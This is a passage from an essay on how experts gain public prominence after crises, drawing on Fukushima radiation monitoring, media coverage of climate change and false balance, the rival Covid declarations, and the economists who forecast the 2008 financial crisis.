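Hayano's independence probably mattered more later. Nobuhiko Ban, a radiation protection specialist, told Normile that people had lost trust in the government and the experts in the field after the accident, but that Hayano had earned a reputation as unbiased and conscientious. From January 2012, Hayano had school lunches in Minamisoma blended and tested every week, at first at his own expense. The tests rarely found more than a trace of radioactive caesium.

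In April 2013 he and his colleagues published body scans of more than 32,000 residents of Fukushima. They reported no detectable caesium in any of the 10,200 children scanned on one hospital's well-shielded machines. Four adults had worrying amounts, which the researchers traced to untested wild mushrooms and boar meat.

Hayano's conclusion was about as reassuring as the one that had earned other scientists the name *goyo gakusha*, but many people accepted it from him, perhaps because he had tested the food and bodies of the people who were worried. He also kept criticising the government, and called its approach to decontamination "silly". The comparison is not quite fair to the advisers who toured Fukushima in March 2011, because he had a year of measurements to draw on and they had hardly any. Some critics still rejected his results. Atsuhito Ennyu, a geochemist active in citizens' monitoring,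 objected that the scanners could miss low levels of caesium and that nobody knew how such levels affected health.

By January 2013 the government's disaster account had more than 600,000 followers, over four times as many as Hayano, while TEPCO's nuclear account had only about 54,000, according to Saito. The government's count is poor evidence of trust, because people also follow an official account for typhoon warnings, but it does show that people had not stopped listening to the government.

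### Whom people trusted

Japanese trust in institutions fell sharply in surveys by the public relations firm Edelman, cited in *Tracing Individual Perceptions of Media Credibility in Post-3.11 Japan*. The share of respondents who trusted the government fell from 51 per cent in 2011 to 24 per cent in 2012, and the share who trusted the media fell from 48 to 33 per cent. The 2011 figures were unusually high, however. Trust in government was 18 percentage points lower in 2012 than in 2010, and trust in the media was only three points lower.

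Tateno and Yokoyama asked more directly about experts in a March 2012 online survey of 1,793 parents in Fukushima and three other parts of Japan. Academic scholars were the most trusted group, chosen by 40 per cent, ahead of relatives (33 per cent) and doctors (29 per cent). NHK and newspapers were still among the most trusted media, and parents trusted social networks less than the researchers had expected. Distrust of the government was the most common reason for anxiety, at 45 per cent, while only 29 per cent blamed their own lack of knowledge.

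These parents had not lost trust in scientists as a group. Scholars who often spoke in the media did worse, at 28.6 per cent, which might mean that being visible reduced trust in them. That number may be a copying error, because the article gives the same percentage and count for doctors. The survey also included only 74 parents from Fukushima prefecture.

Interviews with people closer to the accident are bleaker. *Studies on the Role of Experts in Conveying Safety Information* (Nishizawa, 2025) draws on conversations with residents of Iitate in 2011 and 2012. Experts who concentrated on giving accurate information about health effects did not convince residents who were worried about the radiation they had already received. Nishizawa suggests training scientists for disaster work in empathy and care, and studying their role more closely.

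This suggests that people don't simply replace discredited experts with independent ones. In Iitate, being right about the dose was not enough to earn trust, and a scientist with no ties to the industry might have met the same resistance for the same lecture. But we can't infer from interviews in one village how common this reaction was elsewhere.

### Airtime and retweets

One objection to the case for outsiders is that insiders kept control of most of the coverage. Ito's survey supports this for the first week. The former *New York Times* bureau chief says some major Japanese media began reporting more critically in late summer 2011, but only for a short time. The *Asahi Shimbun*, the second-largest daily, expanded a team of investigative reporters, then gutted it in 2014 after an uproar over a misleading headline about workers leaving the plant. There seems to be no count of expert airtime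 for the months when Koide appeared on major channels, so it is hard to say how close critics came to matching insiders' airtime there.

Critics did much better on Twitter. *Twitter use in scientific communication revealed by visualization of information spreading* (Tsubokura, Onoue and colleagues, 2018) analysed 24 million Japanese tweets and retweets about radiation from March to September 2011. The 100 most retweeted accounts received 31 per cent of all retweets. The researchers used software that compares wording to sort 94 of these accounts into three groups.

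| Group | Accounts | Run by academics |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly factual posts about radiation | 14 | 4 |
| Emotional posts and criticism of the government and TEPCO | 67 | 5 |
| News media | 13 | 0 |

At first the factual group and the critics got about the same number of retweets, but the factual group had fewer accounts, so its average account got nearly five times as many as the average critic. After a month the critics were getting most of the retweets, and this continued for the rest of the period. This timing fits the theory well, since the critics pulled ahead as official reassurances were failing. But the loss of trust in insiders mostly benefited people who weren't experts. Only five of the 67 critical accounts belonged to academics, fewer than belonged to politicians.

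Tsubokura and colleagues say that most of the critics exaggerated the danger. In one tweet they quote as typical, a critic told parents that buying contaminated produce meant supporting TEPCO until their children developed thyroid cancer. But they concede that they did not examine each tweet carefully, and Tsubokura was not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Hayano on measuring residents' exposure.

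### What the health assessments found

The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation concluded in 2013 that exposure from the accident "did not cause any immediate health effects". It also thought that future illness among the public and the vast majority of workers was unlikely to be attributable to the exposure. *Nuclear denial* (2013), an essay that quotes this conclusion, also cites a Fukushima Medical University study in which only 0.7 per cent of people received more than 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from one abdominal CT scan, in the first four months. In an update published in 2021, the UN committee still found no documented harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

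The main dispute is over thyroid cancer. By June 2016 a screening programme in Fukushima had found 173 young people with confirmed or suspected cases, according to Takahashi, who thinks the increase is worrying. The prefecture's expert panel did not think radiation had caused it. The UN committee's 2021 update suggests that very sensitive ultrasound scans had found tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Hayano's scans can't settle the question, because the radioactive iodine that causes thyroid cancer has a half-life of eight days and had disappeared long before 2012. Some scientists still reject the official view. *Take Science Seriously and Value Ethics Greatly* describes the work of one of them, Sakiyama, who served on parliament's inquiry into the accident.

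Some alarming statements were not exaggerated. Kodama told parliament that the plant had released as much radioactive material as 29.6 Hiroshima bombs. The government's own estimate for one form of caesium was 168 times the amount from the bomb. But people in Hiroshima died mainly from the blast, the heat and the radiation of the explosion itself, so comparing fallout is a poor guide to how many people in Fukushima would fall ill.

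The low doses also don't prove that experts were justified in reassuring the public in March 2011. Those experts had few measurements, and doses stayed low partly because the government evacuated people and restricted contaminated food. Still, the radiologists who expected little harm to health seem to have been broadly right, while the engineers who had called the plant safe were badly wrong. People who dismissed both groups as *goyo gakusha* were faulting the radiologists for a mistake the engineers had made.

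## The case for political conflict and organised interests: climate change after 1988

Koide and Kodama reached the Japanese public partly because members of parliament invited them to speak. Politicians often have their own reasons for such invitations. Once a danger seems to call for a tax, a ban or a shutdown, some people stand to lose money or votes and others to gain them. Each side then looks for experts whose views help it, and arranges hearings, press officers and introductions to reporters for them.

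In a field of a thousand researchers, a few will usually doubt what the rest believe, and hardly anyone outside the field will have heard of them. A party or a trade association can make them prominent just by finding them and paying for publicity, without bribing anyone. If experts gain public authority this way, the prominent ones will be useful to one side or the other, and scientists with mixed views will have few backers.

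In the United States, this began before public attention surged in 1988. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that global warming could be catastrophic, and days later the National Academy of Sciences published a much calmer report. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration used the Academy's report to call the EPA's alarmist, and the dispute reached national television. According to AIP, people's opinions on environmental regulation were already a good predictor of whether they expected warming, and scientists with more ambiguous views struggled to be heard.

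### The summer of 1988

James Hansen told a Senate committee about global warming in November 1987, and few reporters took notice. On 23 June 1988 he told the same committee he was 99 per cent confident the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next day.

Hansen was blunter the second time, but the change in the weather was greater. *Climate change and journalistic norms* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2007) lists five events of 1988 that drew attention to climate change: his testimony, the North American heatwave and drought, an international conference in Toronto, a speech by the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and the founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Of the other four, only the heatwave and drought came before his testimony. The Toronto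 conference opened four days after it and Thatcher spoke in September, so the later events may explain why attention lasted but not why it began.

Senator Tim Wirth, a Democrat from Colorado, organised the hearing and later said that his office had picked a date likely to be hot. He also told an interviewer that his staff had opened the windows the night before to make the air conditioning less effective, but he withdrew that story in 2015. The temperature in Washington reached about 37°C on the day of the hearing, and television cameras showed Hansen sweating.

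Scientific standing does not explain why Hansen was the witness people remembered. Syukuro Manabe, who had pioneered computer models of the climate and later won a Nobel Prize for it, testified at the same hearing and got little attention. He later partly attributed this to his accent. Two other witnesses had ties to environmental campaign groups. George Woodwell was a founder and board member of two, and Michael Oppenheimer worked for the Environmental Defense Fund.

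The 1988 presidential election helped too, whereas the 2000 election crowded the StarLink maize recall out of the news. As a candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight "the greenhouse effect with the White House effect", and senators introduced two climate bills soon after Hansen spoke.

Many climate scientists thought Hansen had claimed too much. In June 1989 *Science* reported their criticism under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Like Hansen, most of them expected the world to warm, but they thought natural variation might still explain the warming so far.

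The White House then made Hansen more famous by interfering with his testimony. In May 1989 its budget office edited the written statement he had prepared for a hearing chaired by Senator Al Gore, making his conclusions sound less certain. Hansen told the senators that the words weren't his, and he was front-page news again. Like Anthony Fauci three decades later, he held a government post but became more newsworthy by disagreeing with the government.

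### Stephen Schneider as an interpreter

Hansen mostly talked about his own results. Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, was better known for explaining the whole subject to non-specialists. He had been a guest on *The Tonight Show* in the 1970s, so he already had media skill and some fame when the shock came.

He belonged to a small group of scientists who had decided that governments would do too little unless somebody roused public concern. According to AIP, these scientists had learned that a senator might ignore a visiting academic but would listen to one he had seen on television. They prepared short, roughly accurate lines for reporters, which disgusted some of their colleagues.

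Schneider said openly that a twenty-second television spot left no time for hedged statements, and that promoting concern usually meant "offering few caveats and uncertainties". In a 1989 magazine interview he said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both. For years afterwards opponents quoted the remark without its ending, as proof that climate scientists approved of lying. A more guarded scientist would have given opponents less to quote, but would probably have appeared on television less often.

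### The scientists who disputed the risk

The best-known early opposition came from the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank that three physicists had founded in 1984 to defend Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1989 the institute published a report attributing most of the warming of the previous hundred years to the sun, and briefed White House staff on it.

All three men had high standing in science generally, but none had made his name in climate research. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. William Nierenberg had directed a leading oceanographic institute and chaired the committee that wrote the Academy's calm 1983 report. Robert Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that Hansen now ran. Few reporters or politicians would have noticed a difference between general standing and expertise in climate, and those who wanted reassurance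 from a distinguished scientist had no reason to look for one.

Oil, coal, car and electricity interests also organised, forming the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) names it among the lobby groups that heavily influenced the US government's position. In a 1995 internal draft, the coalition's own scientific advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and that the contrarians' alternative theories were unconvincing. According to a 2009 *New York Times* report, the coalition left out the criticism of the contrarians when it circulated the document.

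In 1998, people from big oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups drew up a plan for selecting and promoting climate experts at the American Petroleum Institute's offices in Washington. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the group's leaked proposal was to recruit "a cadre of scientists" who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a budget of $600,000 for work on the media. The group planned to measure success by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science and the number of times sceptical scientists appeared on talk radio, which is roughly how researchers measure visibility.

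This was a draft, so it is evidence of what the industry wanted but not of what it achieved. But the message also spread within the Republican party. Big Think describes a memo by the pollster Frank Luntz as the playbook that politicians such as George W. Bush followed when they presented climate change as a matter of uncertain science and unfair economic cost. Luntz later told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

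The movement needed only a few scientists. Antilla (2005) puts a group of dissidents at the centre of the campaign against climate science and notes that the United States had more of them than any other country. Conservatives and business interests had set up think tanks and media outlets during the 1970s to oppose regulation of all kinds, according to AIP, so organisations that could publicise the dissidents' views existed before most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect.

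Comparing countries is probably the best way to tell whether political backing mattered. Scientists everywhere had the same evidence, so if contrarians rose because of real weaknesses in it, they should have appeared in the news almost everywhere. *Steering the Climate Discourse* (Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of news coverage in Brazil, China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, which found that climate scepticism was largely limited to the last two. It also cites research across 25 countries, which found that right-wing views were most strongly linked to climate contrarianism in places that depend heavily on fossil fuels. Language may explain some of this, since British papers can easily borrow American arguments, and so may press restrictions in China. But France has a free press and many contentious intellectuals, so the pattern is hard to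 explain without politics.

### Politicians replace scientists in the coverage

*Constructing climate change* (Trumbo, 1996) analysed a decade of coverage in five national American newspapers and divided it into three phases, which differed in whom reporters quoted and what the articles emphasised. Scientists tended to appear in articles about the problem and its causes, while politicians and interest groups tended to appear in articles about judgments and remedies. Scientists became less common sources as the issue grew more political.

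Isopp (2018), in *Mediating Public Science*, reports that in Trumbo's data scientists were the most frequent sources when the subject emerged in the late 1980s, but politicians and interest groups had displaced them by the mid-1990s. A study by Lee Wilkins, cited by Boykoff and Boykoff, puts the turning point very early. Scientists were the most quoted group in 1988, but government officials had overtaken them by 1989 and 1990, so scientists led the coverage for about as long as the shock lasted.

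A much larger count gives a later date. For *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, Chinn, Hart and Soroka used software to search about 62,000 articles. The articles came from 11 newspapers, and the researchers counted mentions of Republicans, Democrats and scientists, according to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*. The newspapers mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but less often from the 2000s on.

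The two dates are probably compatible. Wilkins counted government officials, many of whom work for agencies and have no party label in the news, while Chinn and colleagues looked for the parties. A reporter can also write "scientists say" and then quote a senator at length, so counts of mentions and quotations can differ. Officials seem to have become the main speakers within a year or two, and party conflict seems to have filled the coverage about a decade later.

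Scientists' share of quotations can fall even as they are quoted more often. If they supply 60 of 100 quotations in one year and 120 of 400 a few years later, their share halves from 60 to 30 per cent, but the number of times they are quoted doubles.

The type of event also affects who gets quoted. Isopp recorded what kinds of people made claims in three Canadian newspapers' articles on climate change. In 2007, when the IPCC published a major report, scientists made claims in about 14 per cent of articles in the *Toronto Star*, 15 per cent in the *Globe and Mail* and 10 per cent in the conservative *National Post*. In 2009, the year of the Copenhagen climate summit, the figure was only about 7 per cent, while politicians and officials made claims in more than a quarter of all articles. Columnists also appeared more often than scientists that year in all three papers. Reporters quoted negotiators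 in 2009 because they were covering a negotiation. Climate scientists had not been discredited in the meantime, since the theft of emails from a British research unit came only at the end of that year.

The public debate changed subject, which is the strongest reason not to treat the falling share as a defeat. In 1988 people wanted to know whether the planet was warming, which is a question for climate scientists. Ten years later they were arguing about treaties and petrol prices, on which climate scientists have no special authority. *Source Influence on Journalistic Decisions and News Coverage of Climate Change* (Anderson, 2017) describes how the story moved from the science pages into general news as its focus shifted to policy. Isopp adds that many of the new voices supported the climate scientists implicitly. An entomologist who explains how warming affects monarch butterflies, or an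 economist who estimates what it will cost, assumes that the planet is warming.

Still, some governments did restrict scientists deliberately, and an official post helps an expert only while the people in charge want the expert to talk. In 2007 Canada's government introduced rules to control interviews with scientists at Environment Canada, the federal environment ministry. Media coverage of climate science then fell by more than 80 per cent, according to a leaked ministry document described in a news report that the Canadian Journalism Foundation relays. Four prominent scientists who had regularly spoken for the government appeared in only 12 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2008. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because 2007 was an unusually busy year for climate news.

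### False balance

Politicians and campaigners argued about whether people were causing the warming, as well as about policy. The rise of contrarians matters more because scientists came to agree on the first question. False balance means giving two sides similar space when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Suppose 980 of 1,000 researchers agree and 20 do not, and a news programme invites one guest from each side on 100 occasions. The average dissenter appears five times, while at least 880 members of the majority never appear. Dissenters get 49 times as much airtime per person.

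Boykoff and Boykoff measured how common this was from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They randomly sampled 636 news articles about global warming, leaving out opinion pieces. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles (%) |
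|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.7 |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3 |
| Emphasis on doubts about the human contribution | 6.2 |
| Only the human contribution | 5.9 |

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution. From 1990, there were enough balanced articles each year that coverage differed significantly from the scientific consensus as the researchers defined it. The researchers attribute the change to politics and to a small group of spokespeople and scientists who disputed the climate findings. The timing closely fits the political explanation, since the Marshall Institute's report and the Global Climate Coalition both date from 1989.

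The researchers also judged the early 1990s by a later standard. In its first report in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming so far was about as large as natural variation and that a definite answer might take a decade or more. In 1995 it said that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". A reporter who gave both explanations in 1991 was therefore less wrong than one who did so in 2001, although both are counted the same way in the table.

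Boykoff and Boykoff also report that 78 per cent of articles about what to do gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent options. They treat this as another failure, because they believe scientists had agreed that governments should take mandatory action at once. This criticism is much less convincing, because citizens who accept all the science can still reasonably disagree about how much to spend and whether to use taxes or voluntary schemes.

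### How far false balance has faded

In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues repeated the 2004 study, partly because researchers kept citing it as if nothing had changed. They coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90 per cent presented humans as a significant cause, about 6 per cent gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 4 per cent played down or denied the human role. The balanced share was 7 per cent in the *New York Times* and 4 per cent in the *Washington Post*, both of which were also in the 2004 study.

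The comparison isn't exact. McAllister and colleagues counted an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted, as a report on an emissions bill might, and they left out the *Wall Street Journal*. But they also included letters and opinion pieces, where denial is more likely. Still, a fall from more than half to about one in twenty is too large for differences in method to explain.

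The change seems to have come around 2005. An earlier study that McAllister and colleagues cite found that American papers diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less in 2005 and 2006. British papers did not diverge significantly. Accuracy dipped to 82 per cent in 2010, after the stolen emails and the failure at Copenhagen, and reached 96 per cent in 2015.

Conservative papers improved least. The *National Post* in Canada, the *Daily Telegraph* in Sydney and the *Daily Mail* in Britain each scored between 70 and 73 per cent. American television was more sharply divided. Mayer (2012), in *Stories of Climate Change*, used keyword searches to sort television reports from 2001 to 2010 by the kind of story they told. On ABC, 64 per cent of the stories he identified presented climate change as a looming tragedy and 4 per cent as a hoax. On Fox News, the figures were 23 and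 24 per cent. So fewer outlets now present climate change as a debate between two scientists, but a viewer who stays with one channel may see mostly experts whose views match its politics.

According to Aronczyk and colleagues, contrarians have also moved from denying that people cause climate change towards attacking the proposed solutions. McAllister and colleagues' method would miss most of these attacks, because they removed articles that did not mention the causes of climate change.

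### Honest doubt and the need for another side

Some of the dissent was sincere, and in the first years after Hansen's testimony, scientists who doubted the human contribution to warming, or thought it unproven, were not yet rare. *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* (Lichter, 2008) reports a survey in which more than eight in ten American climate scientists believed that human activity contributed to warming. That share had more than doubled since a 1991 survey, so fewer than half had believed it then.

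Some scientists kept their doubts long after most of their colleagues had changed their minds. Inside Climate News' *Climate Contrarians Overrepresented in Media Coverage, New Survey Finds* describes a survey of nearly 1,900 scientists in which 90 per cent of those with more than ten peer-reviewed articles named human greenhouse gases as the main driver of recent warming. Richard Lindzen, a respected meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told British MPs in 2014 that doing nothing for 50 years would be better than current policies. He may well have meant it, but his sincerity doesn't explain why a parliamentary committee wanted to hear him. Organised interests can promote a sincere scientist as easily as a cynical one, and probably with better results, because a sincere scientist is more convincing.

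Journalists had reasons to look for disagreement that had nothing to do with industry. A reporter on deadline usually has neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim, so they quote both sides instead. Conflict between people also makes a better story than a committee's report. *Framing Climate Change* (Stecula and Merkley, 2019) adds that balance protects reporters from attacks on their credibility and preserves their access to sources in both camps.

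Newsrooms' habit of balancing opposing views explains why a small number of contrarians could get so much attention. But Stecula and Merkley point out that reporters can balance a story only if another side presents itself. Newsroom habits were much the same in 1988, when coverage mostly followed the scientists, as in 1990, when it did not. By 1990, however, reporters could call people who would supply the other view, and a government reluctant to act gave them a reason to. The organised effort helps explain why those people were available to quote.

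Ordinary voters divided over climate change later than the experts' backers did. As late as 1997, according to Stecula and Merkley, Republicans were as likely as Democrats to call it a serious problem. In Mayer's figures, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 62 per cent in 2007 to 35 per cent in October 2009, while the science was getting stronger. The Center for Public Interest Communications' *Meet the New Spokespeople For Climate Change* (2014) summarises an analysis of 75 opinion surveys, which found that statements by political leaders moved public opinion more than severe weather did. Parties therefore seem to have taught their supporters which experts to believe, rather than following an existing division among voters.

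### Two declarations on Covid

In the comparison of 386 people on each side of the climate dispute, the contrarians had far fewer citations than the scientists they opposed. One Covid dispute had eminent researchers on both sides, which makes it easier to see what else affected their prominence.

Professors Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October 2020. They proposed protecting old and vulnerable people while everyone else went back to normal life and became immune by catching the virus. They had written the declaration at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, and the day after its release they met the US health secretary, Alex Azar.

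Ten days later *The Lancet* published the John Snow Memorandum, which argued that nobody could keep the virus away from the vulnerable while it spread freely among the young, and that governments should suppress it until vaccines arrived. Officials also opposed the declaration. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told Fauci in an email that it needed a "quick and devastating published take down".

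John Ioannidis compared the two groups in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories* (2022). He searched a citation database and Twitter for the key signatories, whom the organisers had listed by name at the start.

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most cited in their field | 21 | 15 |
| With a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
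| With more than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

The most cited scientists made up 45 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other. Ioannidis concluded that both groups had many excellent scientists, and that the memorandum's stronger presence on social media may have made its view seem dominant.

His method can't support the second part of this claim. Organisers choose their key signatories, so we can't tell from a short list of eminent names how many experts agree with them. If 95 per cent of 10,000 qualified scientists had favoured the memorandum, the other side would still have had 500 to choose from. The signatories also came from 30 fields, and being highly cited in one of them does not make someone an expert on epidemics.

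Critics, among them the surgeon and blogger David Gorski, particularly disliked his use of the Kardashian index. The geneticist Neil Hall had proposed it in 2014, as a joke about scientists who are famous for being famous. It divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number that their citations would predict:

K = followers / (43.3 × citations^0.32)

Someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers by this formula, so having 50,000 gives them an index of about 61. Hall had fitted the formula to only 40 scientists, years before the pandemic brought virologists and epidemiologists huge audiences. A high score in 2021 could mean that a scientist was a shallow self-promoter, or that the scientist had answered people's urgent questions about a virus. Critics also noted that Ioannidis was not neutral, since he had worked with Bhattacharya on a disputed study of Covid antibodies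 in California.

Twitter follower counts also leave out the help most relevant to the political explanation. Bhattacharya and his co-authors had fewer followers, but they had the support of a think tank and of sympathetic newspapers and television hosts, and they met a cabinet member within a day of the declaration. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, the post Collins had held when he wrote his email.

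## Had the experts who rose been right? Early warnings before 2008 and other shocks

An expert can gain public authority through office, fame, independence or political backing without having understood the danger. But a shock also makes people look for early warners, the experts who publicly warned of the danger before it was widely covered. The financial crisis is the best case for checking whether those who became famous deserved their fame, because economists publish forecasts with dates and numbers.

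A forecast could match some stages of the crash and miss others. American house prices began to fall in 2006, and borrowers defaulted on mortgages that lenders had made carelessly. Banks turned out to hold a large share of the losses, often in securities that nobody could value. From August 2007 banks were afraid to lend to each other. After Lehman Brothers failed, they lost much of the short-term funding they depended on, and the American recession became global.

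### What four famous early warners had said

Nouriel Roubini of New York University became the best-known of those who had predicted the crisis. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009), a survey of people who had predicted it, reports that in summer 2005 he expected American house prices to fall by at least 30 per cent in real terms within three years. *Seeing Crises Clearly* (Loungani, 2009) reports that in September 2006 he told staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the risk of an American recession the following year was more than 50 per cent. Two weeks later, Salon (2006) reported that he had raised this to more than 70 per cent. He was right, though the recession began only in December 2007, the last month of the year he had forecast.

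Retellings have expanded on Roubini's speech. In *Dr. Doom*, a *New York Times Magazine* profile, Mihm (2008) writes that Roubini described how mortgage securities would unravel and the global financial system would shudder to a halt. *The Return of Dr. Doom*, a blog post, calls the speech "often misreported" and quotes his closing summary. In that summary, he forecast a recession that interest rate cuts would not prevent and that would hurt other countries, but he did not mention bank failures. He may have said more earlier in the talk. In FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), a *Financial Times* writer who read the whole speech credits him with arguing that a housing collapse would cause wider financial trouble.

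Roubini described the banking crisis much more fully at a second IMF seminar, on 13 September 2007, but lending between banks had frozen a month earlier. According to the IMF (2007) summary, he spoke about the freeze, securities too opaque to value and uncertainty about who held the losses. He discussed possible losses of $50 billion to $150 billion on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and did not expect a global recession. In April 2009 the IMF estimated losses on American loans and securities of all kinds at $2.7 trillion, and world output shrank that year.

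*The many crises of Nouriel Roubini*, by two economists at the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian free-market think tank, argues that Roubini predicted a different crisis from the one that happened. For years he had expected America's trade and borrowing deficit to bring down the dollar and push up interest rates, but in 2008 the dollar rose and interest rates fell. He also forecast zero growth for the last quarter of 2006, when the economy grew by 3 per cent, and in January 2007 he wrote that an outright recession had become less likely. Many other economists had also expected a dollar crisis. Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018) says it is only half true that economists failed to see a crisis coming, and INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* adds that they were concentrating on China when the trouble was in banks' balance sheets.

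Raghuram Rajan came closer to describing the mechanism. In August 2005, as the IMF's chief economist, he spoke to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The published speech, Rajan (2005), *The Greenspan Era*, starts from the way investment managers are paid. Their income rises steeply when returns are good and falls less when returns are bad, so they have a reason to take risks that almost never cause a loss but cause an enormous one when they do. They also copy each other, because a manager who loses money along with everybody else does not fall behind. Banks were selling ordinary loans but often kept the first losses on packages of mortgages. They had also come to rely on markets for ready cash, so they might be unable to provide it in another crisis, although they had done so in 1998. Rajan thought all this might create a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic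 meltdown".

Rajan's argument explains why the banks were so fragile better than Roubini's known warnings of 2005 and 2006 do. But Rajan gave no date and did not say that housing would be the trigger. He said in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009) that he had thought a crisis was possible but had never expected one this bad.

Robert Shiller of Yale, who had helped create the main index of American house prices, identified the trigger, a fall in those prices. In the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* he warned that further rises in house and share prices could end in large falls and possibly a worldwide recession. He called this a serious risk but not inevitable. In August 2006 he and Karl Case wrote that there was a significant risk of rising defaults, "serious trouble in financial markets" and an early recession. He got the order of events right but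 said less about the banks.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader, wrote in *The Black Swan* (2007) that the mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be sitting on a barrel of dynamite, and that large, interlinked banks could all fail together. The government took over Fannie Mae in September 2008. Taleb had found a weakness in the system, which is useful, but he named no date or trigger, and his main argument was that nobody can forecast such events. Elfenbein (2009), in *Nouriel Roubini in TNR*, scorned a magazine's claim that the book had predicted a catastrophe.

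### How their prominence changed

Only Roubini rose from near obscurity. In *It Is Safe To Resume Ignoring The Prophets Of Doom....Right?*, Davidson (2012) recalls interviewing him in 2005, when he was a "relatively unknown" economist. By November 2006 Roubini was on the business channel CNBC (Calculated Risk, 2006, *Roubini on CNBC and more*). In August 2008, a month before Lehman failed, Mihm called him a "respected but formerly obscure academic" in a profile. In 2009 the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked him 44th among the 50 most influential people in finance, and he was the only economics professor on the list.

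Calculated Risk (2008) pointed out that he was obscure only to the general public. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, he had run a free web page that the *New York Times* recommended to its readers, and he had later advised the US Treasury.

The other three were already prominent. Rajan held one of the most senior posts in economics when he gave his warning. The first edition of Shiller's book had come out in March 2000, just as technology shares peaked, and Taleb had a bestseller before Lehman failed. The crisis added to their authority. Rajan, for example, testified to a Senate committee in 2009 and advised India's prime minister. But if a shock mainly rewarded foresight, one would expect more little-known people to have become prominent, because some of them had also foreseen the crisis.

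### The early warners who stayed obscure

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, searched for people who had predicted the crisis. To qualify, they had to explain how they reached their conclusion, connect the housing market to a recession, make the prediction themselves in public and give some idea of timing. Twelve people qualified, including Roubini and Shiller, but two of the four people most famous for predicting the crisis are not on the list. Bezemer left out Rajan because he had given no timing, and Taleb is also absent.

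Bezemer describes all but one of the twelve as analysts of global fame, which is hard to accept. One was Jens Kjaer Sørensen, a graduate student in Copenhagen who put his warning in a master's thesis. Sørensen's supervisor, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, was known mainly in Denmark. Some of the less famous forecasters were precise enough to check:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Harrison, British commentator | 2005: property market turns in late 2007 or early 2008 | British house prices began falling in November 2007 |
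| Dean Baker, Washington think tank | November 2006: US economy shrinks 0.7% in 2007 | It grew about 2%; recession began that December |
| Steve Keen, University of Western Sydney | December 2006: Australia soon in recession, or already in one | Australia avoided a recession |
| Wynne Godley, Levy Economics Institute | April 2007: US growth slows almost to zero by 2008, then recovers | Growth turned negative in 2008 |
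| Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Monash University | 2007: Danish house prices fall by up to 40% | Down 12% by the end of 2008 |
| Eric Janszen, American investor | December 2007: US shares begin a fall like Japan's 40% in 1990 | The Dow Jones index lost about a third in 2008 |

Godley's record is especially good, though he never became nearly as famous as Roubini. He had argued since 2000 that American growth depended on households borrowing more each year, and that it would falter as soon as the borrowing slowed. When he made his April 2007 forecast, the Congressional Budget Office expected growth to average 2.85 per cent until 2010.

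Access to an audience may explain the difference better than accuracy does. Godley was 80, worked at a small college in New York State and wrote technical papers about the balances between sectors of the economy. Janszen wrote for subscribers. Kurt Richebächer, a German banker who had warned of a housing bubble since 2001, also published a newsletter. He died in August 2007, two weeks after the credit markets froze. Madsen and Harrison wrote about smaller countries. Roubini, by contrast, wrote a free blog about the American economy, ran a company with 40 staff and had cultivated reporters during an earlier crisis. Peter Schiff, a stockbroker on the list, became well known through television debates and a book called *Crash Proof*.

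This fits the earlier idea of a threshold and a ranking. A correct warning got people considered, and media skill and existing contacts then seem to have decided which of them became stars. But nobody appears to have counted news coverage of the twelve, so this interpretation rests on impressions of how well known they were.

### Why one correct warning is weak evidence

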